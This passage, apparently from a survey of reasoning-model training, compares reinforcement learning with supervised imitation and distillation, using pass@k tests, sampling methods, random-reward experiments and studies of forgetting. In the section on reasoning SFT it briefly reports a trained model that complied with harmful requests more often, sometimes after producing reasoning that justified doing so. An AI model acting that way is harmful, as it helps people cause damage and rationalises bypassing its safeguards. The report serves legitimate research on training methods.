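Because nobody can check everything in a large model's pretraining data, researchers compare how many problems the model solves before and after RL, giving both versions the same number of attempts. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained version as the number of attempts grows. This happens in most published tests, but not all, and researchers disagree about what it means.

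### Where the base model catches up

The best-known test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The base models for mathematics were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples. The models had 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on two short competitions.

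With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook them. On the Minerva quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, RL-trained models led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but lost that lead as attempts increased. Results on programming problems and questions about images followed the same pattern.

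Yue and colleagues also followed a single RL run, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and testing it on 821 others. The figures below are percentages of problems solved.

| Training updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
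| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the single-attempt score nearly tripled, while the score over 256 attempts fell by only about five points. This fall doesn't always happen. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Their data therefore give more support to the claim that RL rarely widens the range of solvable problems than to the claim that RL always narrows it.

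The RL-trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school word problems, the base model and the RL-trained model each had 25 such problems, and the researchers found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base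 model's and 23 of the RL-trained model's. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity (average unpredictability per token) under the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result, and that reasoning learned through SFT or distillation is much less predictable under the base model. But an average over tokens can hide a rare, decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains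 one token that the base model would produce once in 10,000 tries, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model will almost never write the solution.

The model distilled from R1, described in an earlier section, stayed ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. An RL-trained version of the same base model lost its lead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new reasoning patterns, while RL as researchers then practised it could not. The distilled model learned from a much larger model's outputs, so the comparison is partly between having a strong teacher and having none.

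### What the RL model still contributes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 test problems from the RL training data. They also tested a hybrid of the base and RL models. The hybrid samples each token from the base model unless the two models' first choices differ, in which case it takes the RL model's choice. The first choices differed at only about 4% of tokens.

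| Attempts | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead again disappeared, this time at 256 attempts. The hybrid scored almost as well as the RL model in single attempts and six points higher at 256. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole response, in proportions that matched the hybrid's single-attempt score, gave only 61.5% at 256 attempts. So the RL model's choices were useful on problems that it did not solve by itself. It may have failed on those problems because its attempts had become too alike. Over 16 attempts at a problem, it produced an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have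 not established this as the cause, and the hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could still be due to chance.

An RL model's own pass@k can therefore understate what the model learned from RL. Its failure on some problems that the base model solves may be a side effect of repetitive sampling, which developers might be able to reverse without giving up the gain. Raising the temperature is apparently not enough. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the RL model's output was as varied as the base model's, the RL model still solved fewer problems over many attempts.

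### Raising scores by sampling differently

If RL mostly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method called power sampling, which samples whole responses in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for the response and $\alpha$ is 4.

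Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin with A, which leads to one solution with probability 40%, or with B, which leads to three solutions with probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, a low temperature weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $0.6^2$, and picks A 31% of the time. Power sampling weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $3 \times 0.2^2$, and picks A 57% of the time. It favours a beginning that leads to one very likely solution over a beginning that leads to several less likely ones.

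Computing these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible response. Karan and Du approximate them by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and keeping or rejecting the new version based mainly on its probability under the base model. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. The table gives Karan and Du's single-attempt scores on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

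| Model and subject | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
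| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models, and it did better than GRPO when allowed many attempts. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for more than half of GRPO's gain in those two comparisons, so ordinary sampling is a weak baseline. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini is also less impressive than it looks, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

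The method worked much less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the RL gain for three base models. On AIME, where solutions are longer, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A better sampler might help, since so few rewrites may not come close to the intended distribution. For now, sharpening explains a good part of RL's effect on easier mathematics but little of its effect on AIME.

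The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the RL gain. Zhang and colleagues then tried to copy the RL model's use of "Wait" with fixed rules for where to insert the word, but this cut the score to 4.5%. Most of the benefit came from choices that depended on the particular solution, and the fixed rules couldn't reproduce those choices.

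### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

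This is puzzling because a random reward is independent of the response, which makes the average policy-gradient update zero. A model learns nothing on average from imitating its own unselected output for the same reason. Real training can still change the model by chance or through details of the algorithm that the policy-gradient formula leaves out. One is clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Some researchers think that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems. Others calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter.

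Memorisation may also play a part. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between the two model families and also found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format made the base model much worse at answering them. Part of the apparent gain from RL may therefore be a recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

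*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with random rewards improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain such gains. The study compared two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, by training both on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the mid-training version generated the responses, it improved by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the pretraining version improved by 2.9. Because the training data and rewards were the same, the difference came from how the models differed before this training.

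Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that run's group was only 4.5 points. The average is a better measure of what random rewards do, because picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the correct answers, even though the rewards contained no information about correctness.

A higher score after RL doesn't by itself show that a model learned from the reward. A study that uses only Qwen2.5 models and older tests needs a random-reward comparison to check whether the score would have risen anyway.

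### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced gradient training with random search. Their method adds random noise to all of a pretrained model's parameters, tests the result on a task, and repeats this many times. It then keeps the best versions and combines their answers to new questions by voting. Many of the altered models did better than the original on particular reasoning tasks. Gan and Isola infer that a sufficiently large pretrained model is surrounded in parameter space by specialised models that are easy to find.

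*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) offers a simpler account. Its method leaves the network unchanged and adds a fixed random amount to each token's score, making some tokens slightly more likely throughout the output. This recovered the gains and sometimes exceeded them. The paper does not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but the improvements evidently don't require it.

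These results fit the earlier argument that RL needs few bits of information when the model already has the ability. The method still uses correct answers to check each version before keeping it. It is a crude form of learning from reward, and it can only work if some small random change already helps.

### Problems that base models never solve

Standard tests leave little room to show a new ability. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many open base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when they get 1,024 attempts per problem. To build a harder test, the researchers started with 53,682 competition problems. They kept those that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 failed in 16 attempts, provided that at least one of two stronger models could reproduce the listed answer. They then gave each of 21 smaller open models 1,024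 attempts at every remaining problem.

This left 181 problems that at least one of the eleven base models never solved and 41 that none of them solved. The problems are not especially hard for people; GPT-5's estimates of their human difficulty had a median of 4 on a ten-point scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at each problem its base model had failed, and counted how many it solved.

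| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Share now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Long RL | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Longer RL | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL with more exploration | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The two Nemotron models come from ProRL, the best-known attempt to show that RL can expand what a model can solve. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model distilled from R1 for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They reported that the model solved more problems when allowed many attempts at each, including puzzles that the base model never solved, and that the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest.

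MATH-Beyond gives much less support for expansion. The 1.8-point improvement from version 1 to version 2 comes from solving 11 problems instead of 9. Even these small gains may be partly luck. A model that fails 1,024 times could have a success rate as high as 1 in 340, so a second run of the base model might also solve a few of the problems. The comparison by Wu and colleagues, described in the section on reward theory, was even less favourable, since the questions the ProRL model could no longer solve outnumbered those it newly solved by more than three to one.

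ProRL's own results are compatible with this. MATH-Beyond consists entirely of competition mathematics, which the R1 student had already learned from its teacher. A model has more to discover in a logic puzzle with unfamiliar rules, and the same method solves many instances of the puzzle, so solving one can help the model solve the others.

The distilled Qwen3 models did far better than any of the RL models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the comparison is not like for like, because the training setups differed. The distilled models' results still show that networks of this size can solve most of these problems. The RL gains were small because the solutions were hard to find without a teacher, not because the networks couldn't represent them.

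### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to ensure that RL had successful attempts to reinforce. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find problems at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the smaller model on the solutions with SFT. They then ran RL on problems suited to the model's current level. They repeated this process three times.

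Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score at 256 attempts on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 rose by 9.8 points after training, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models failed in only 38 cases where the base model had succeeded, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

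It is less clear what the models learned. Cai and colleagues do not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of RL, and about 100 good examples can change how a model lays out its work. The base models' scores were also oddly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68% of AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 in the same number of attempts. A tight length limit or a strict answer format could account for much of the gap. If so, the base model could have solved some of the "new" problems under other conditions. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also disagree, as the published scores imply 53 unsolved problems but the separate count is 86.

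The result still suggests that reinforcement learning usually fails to expand a model's capabilities because there are too few successes to reinforce, as the experiments with fully known training data also found. It also suggests that a small amount of imitation can supply those successes. It doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

### What pass@k can show

An automatic check can reject right answers as well as accept lucky ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some common checking programs read only the first boxed answer, or marked "C" wrong because the answer key had "C) 1000". Such errors lower a base model's score more than a trained model's if the base model has not learned the expected format. When models get one attempt per problem, RL can therefore appear to have taught mathematics when it has taught formatting. Over many attempts, the base model will sometimes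 use the right format by chance, which is another reason its score catches up with the trained model's.

A more basic difficulty is that the number of attempts needed to reveal an ability depends on the length of the task. If a base model must get every step of a problem right, then to have an even chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, the model needs to get each step right 9% of the time on a three-step problem and 69% of the time on a 20-step problem. Base models may therefore catch up with RL-trained models on short mathematics problems but never on long tasks, even if RL had the same effect on the individual steps in both.

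Now suppose that the base model gets each of the 20 steps right 10% of the time. It would complete the task once in $10^{20}$ attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, one success would take about 3,000 years. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

One can call this greater reliability. The base model could already take every step, so RL taught it no new kind of step. The whole solution always had some probability, so in principle it would have appeared at a large enough $k$. On this view, RL made the model's knowledge from pretraining usable.

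One can also call it a new capability, because no practical test would have shown that the base model could do the task, and no user could have used the model to do it. If a probability of $10^{-20}$ counted as an ability, a program that types random letters would also have many abilities. Someone who plays each note of a piano piece correctly one time in ten cannot play the piece, and people would not describe learning it through years of practice as only a gain in reliability.

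The better description seems to depend on whether anyone can recognise a right step before the task ends. If a program can check each step, the base model can try each one 64 times, keep a right answer, and finish the task 98% of the time. In that case, RL mainly saves computing power. If only the final result can be checked, the base model has no way to pick out its right attempts at each step. RL then supplies an ability the base model lacked, which is choosing well. For predicting what a model will be able to do, this second case is a new capability, even though the separate steps came from imitation.

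### The scale of the evidence

Nearly all these measurements come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the RL runs lasted hundreds of updates on short problems with a single final answer. Leading companies train much larger models with far more RL, on tasks that include long sequences of actions, so these results may not apply to their models.

The closest thing to a test at that scale is a preliminary experiment that Yue and colleagues describe in slides for NeurIPS 2025. They tested Magistral Medium, a model they considered near the frontier in reasoning, which the French company Mistral trained with RL alone. They say that their conclusion held, but the slides give no figures. The model is also now well over a year old.

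Nobody seems to have published a large-k comparison of a leading 2026 model with its own base model. Outsiders can't easily make one, because companies rarely release the base models of their best systems. The companies could, and the most informative version would use long tasks on which each step can be scored separately. This would show whether RL had raised the success rate of steps the base model already took, or had produced steps the base model never took in thousands of tries.

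## Demonstrations and reward compared on the same model

Comparing a trained model with its base model shows what one kind of training added, but not what the other kind would have added instead. To find out, researchers train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on reward. The outcome depends heavily on who wrote the demonstrations and how many there were.

### RL early in pretraining

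Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much pretraining a model needs before RL can improve it. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained several versions of each copy on the same mathematics problems. They trained one version by SFT on a single worked solution per problem, and another by SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem on average. They trained a third directly with RL, using only a reward for the right final answer and a small one for correct formatting. They trained others with SFT and then RL, the usual order.

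After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL without prior SFT gave better single-attempt scores than SFT on one solution per problem, and did about as well as SFT followed by RL. So at this level of difficulty, a model can learn from its own attempts almost everything that a single set of demonstrations would teach it.

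The 18% comes from a favourable run. Before 10 billion tokens, some runs failed only because of the random seed. In one of them, the training reward rose almost exactly as in a successful run, but the model's single-attempt score on GSM8K barely improved and its score over 32 attempts got worse. SFT also improved with more demonstrations. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat direct RL at 8 and 32 attempts, and SFT followed by RL had the best single-attempt score.

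On MATH, a test of harder competition problems, direct RL stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the small one had. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining, direct RL matched SFT. The added text included worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model still learned from demonstrations, but during pretraining.

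On GSM8K, RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 (expansion). RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 (sharpening). Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening in other studies comes from the SFT stage, because RL finds few new solutions when the model has already been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions.

This result conflicts less with Yue and colleagues' results in the previous section than it seems to. SFT had itself raised pass@32 considerably, and both routes ended at about the same level, so the order of training mostly determined which stage produced the gain. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to distinguish a new ability from greater reliability. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, and one that solves it 18% of the time has a 99.8% chance.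 Yue and colleagues' base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained versions.

Outside mathematics, SFT lowered the average score on six general tests by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the model had imitated one solution per problem or many. Direct RL left the average almost unchanged. Some of this difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and was 40 times higher for SFT. Bansal and colleagues also computed an RL update and an SFT update at every step and applied the average of the two. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the general scores, but its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone.

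### Memorising and generalising

The usual summary of this field is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, some initial SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt explained this. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, which used compass points during training and words such as "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

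| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

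The figures for direction words are shares of correct steps, and the others are success rates. SFT made the model worse in every test, and RL made it better. But RL's gains on new card values were small and depended on the model revising its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. The gain was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. RL also needed the initial SFT, because without it the model's output rambled so much that the checker could not find an answer to reward.

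Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason for the collapse under SFT. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt replaced these with numbers, the models scored zero. When Lin and colleagues kept the new prompt but accepted the old commands as answers, one model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied during training. Giving the commands different random names in each training example largely solved the problem.

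Harder puzzles required a different change, which was to add written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban.

| Training | Same kind of puzzle | Commands renamed as numbers | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 57% | 28% |
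| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after a little SFT | 90% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

This refutes the idea that next-token prediction can teach only memorised answers. It is weaker evidence that developers can do without RL, because the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, another model that had been trained with RL on the same tasks. The RL runs may also have been poor, since the Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after the best SFT.

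Some reported failures of SFT may also result from stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere. Over eight passes, scores on several other tests first fell and then rose above their starting point. By the end, the score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced both scores. However, the model trained on the good reasoning data complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after generating reasoning that justified doing so.

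The most direct challenge is that most studies give RL more data than SFT, because RL makes many attempts at each problem while SFT uses one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the model's average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL at mathematics but not on the general tests. They then gave SFT as many correct solutions as the RL run had produced, about 39,000, and most of the gap closed. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the RL run's total number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL. With a mixture of 90% data from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, it did slightly better.

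Surprisingly, imitating wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong attempts still contain correct steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that the model used these methods more often on the other tests as the data grew.

Like Lin and colleagues, they got their best demonstrations from a model that had already been through RL. Their result suggests that SFT can pass on what RL has found, including its breadth, if there are enough examples. Part of the original gap may also have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model that imitated only Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form that could be scored.

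### Why on-policy training preserves other abilities

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already has (catastrophic forgetting). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of three tasks and measured the average change across the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Figures below are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

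| Model | Task trained | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
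| | Arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lower learning rates reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. So the size of the updates does not explain the whole difference.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern and proposed an explanation. Many tasks have several equally good solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model is asked for any even digit and says "4" 60% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and "7" 10% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives 67% for "4" and 33% for "2". Training it to imitate a demonstrator who always says "2" would give 100% for "2". Both resulting models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.11 nats when keeping correct answers and 1.20 when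 imitating the demonstrator. In an idealised setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient ends at the successful policy with the smallest divergence.

They tested this with a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd, where any digit with the right parity counted as correct. How far the trained network diverged from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot of an earlier task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, whichever method they used. Because the task was simple, they could calculate the set of labels that would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In language models the relationship was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, and Chen and colleagues report that it did not always hold in their experiments.

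The two groups agree more firmly that the source of the training text is the decisive factor. Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own attempts and learns from failures, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. A method that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored its failures preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used good and bad examples from outside caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. They also got most of RL's benefit by using SFT on the model's own correct answers, but only if they collected new answers at the start of each pass rather than relying on answers from the starting model.

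External demonstrations can harm a model even when every answer is right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classification model that SFT also fits the demonstrator's style, and that this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. On-policy data may not be enough to prevent forgetting, though. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot models that learned one task after another by RL, on-policy training was one of three ingredients that prevented forgetting, and removing any of them brought it back. RL can also narrow a model's range within the subject it is trained on, as the losses in pass@k at high k showed, while its scores on unrelated tests stay the same.

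### Learning from a stronger model

Few methods work better for making a small model as capable as possible than training it on demonstrations from a much stronger model. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared this approach with RL. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, trained by RL for more than 10,000 updates, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained by SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6%. R1 itself, about twenty times as large, scored 79.8%.

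Distillation takes little compute because the teacher has already done the searching. Suppose a student would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. With RL, the student would generate 100 million tokens on average to get its first success. A teacher that can solve the problem supplies a solution in 10,000 tokens. Distillation also avoids the slow part of RL, which is generating the student's attempts during training.

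This comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher, R1, which learned to reason largely through RL. It shows that a small model learns more from what a large model discovered through RL than from doing RL itself. It doesn't show how R1 could have been produced by distillation when no stronger reasoning model was available to copy.

The teacher's lead also helps only if the student can use it. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, SFT on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B gave an average of 50.3 on five mathematics tests, while RL on the student gave 50.9. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that distillation can beat RL in fairly small models, but that the student's skills may transfer less well to new tasks.

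### A signal for every token of the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation combines RL's use of the learner's own attempts with imitation's signal at every token. The teacher gives its own probability for each token the student chose. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the signal for token $t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

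If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is −3.9. Where the two agree, it is zero. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens goes wrong because of one bad substitution. RL would give every token the same negative advantage, while this signal singles out the substitution. As in DAgger, errors compound less because the student trains on situations it gets into itself.

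Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation in its 2025 technical report on Qwen3. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. Given 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 90.0% of the problems at least once both before and after RL, and 93.3% after on-policy distillation. This last gain is only one problem out of 30, but the roughly tenfold difference in GPU hours is too large to be due to chance in the test.

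The method still depends on a good teacher, because it rewards agreement with the teacher and so discourages correct steps to which the teacher assigns low probability. One way to avoid needing a second model is to give the teacher more information instead of more ability. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the student given feedback on its attempt, such as an error message. On a programming task, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO. SFT on the same self-teacher's successful programs taught the student much less and caused more forgetting, although it used the same source of information. This is further evidence that it matters who writes the training text.

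### When trial and error finds nothing

Demonstrations are most valuable when a learner would otherwise never succeed. *Demo2Skill* (Xiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. The system takes a video filmed from a person's point of view and rebuilds the scene in a simulator. A software agent then writes a program that moves a robot hand through the same task, runs it, and revises it when the hand slips or misses. On 60 simulated cases, control policies solved 33 when they had successful actions to refer to, but without them solved none within the budget the researchers allowed.

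The trial and error here seems to revise programs rather than a network's parameters, so it is analogous to RL but doesn't test it. Zero successes in 60 cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, and there might have been some with a larger budget. But the pattern matches the experiments with small worlds, where practice was useless until a complete success occurred. Skills that came from demonstrations still needed practice. In a separate test, four of them solved 11 of 61 varied cases at first and 55 after further revision in the simulator.

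### What changes inside the network

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL had altered only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the models they examined, while SFT altered most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to rounding. Developers often store parameters in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001, a typical size in RL, leaves the parameter unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well and the changes were no longer confined to a few parameters.

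RL's updates are therefore small, but not restricted to a special part of the network. Their size is also a poor predictor of their effects. In the experiment with digits, the total change in the parameters explained only about a third of the variation in forgetting.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared how much RL and SFT damaged circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. SFT learned the new task faster than RL but disrupted more of the existing circuits. This agrees with the behavioural tests, though the study covers only one small model and one task.

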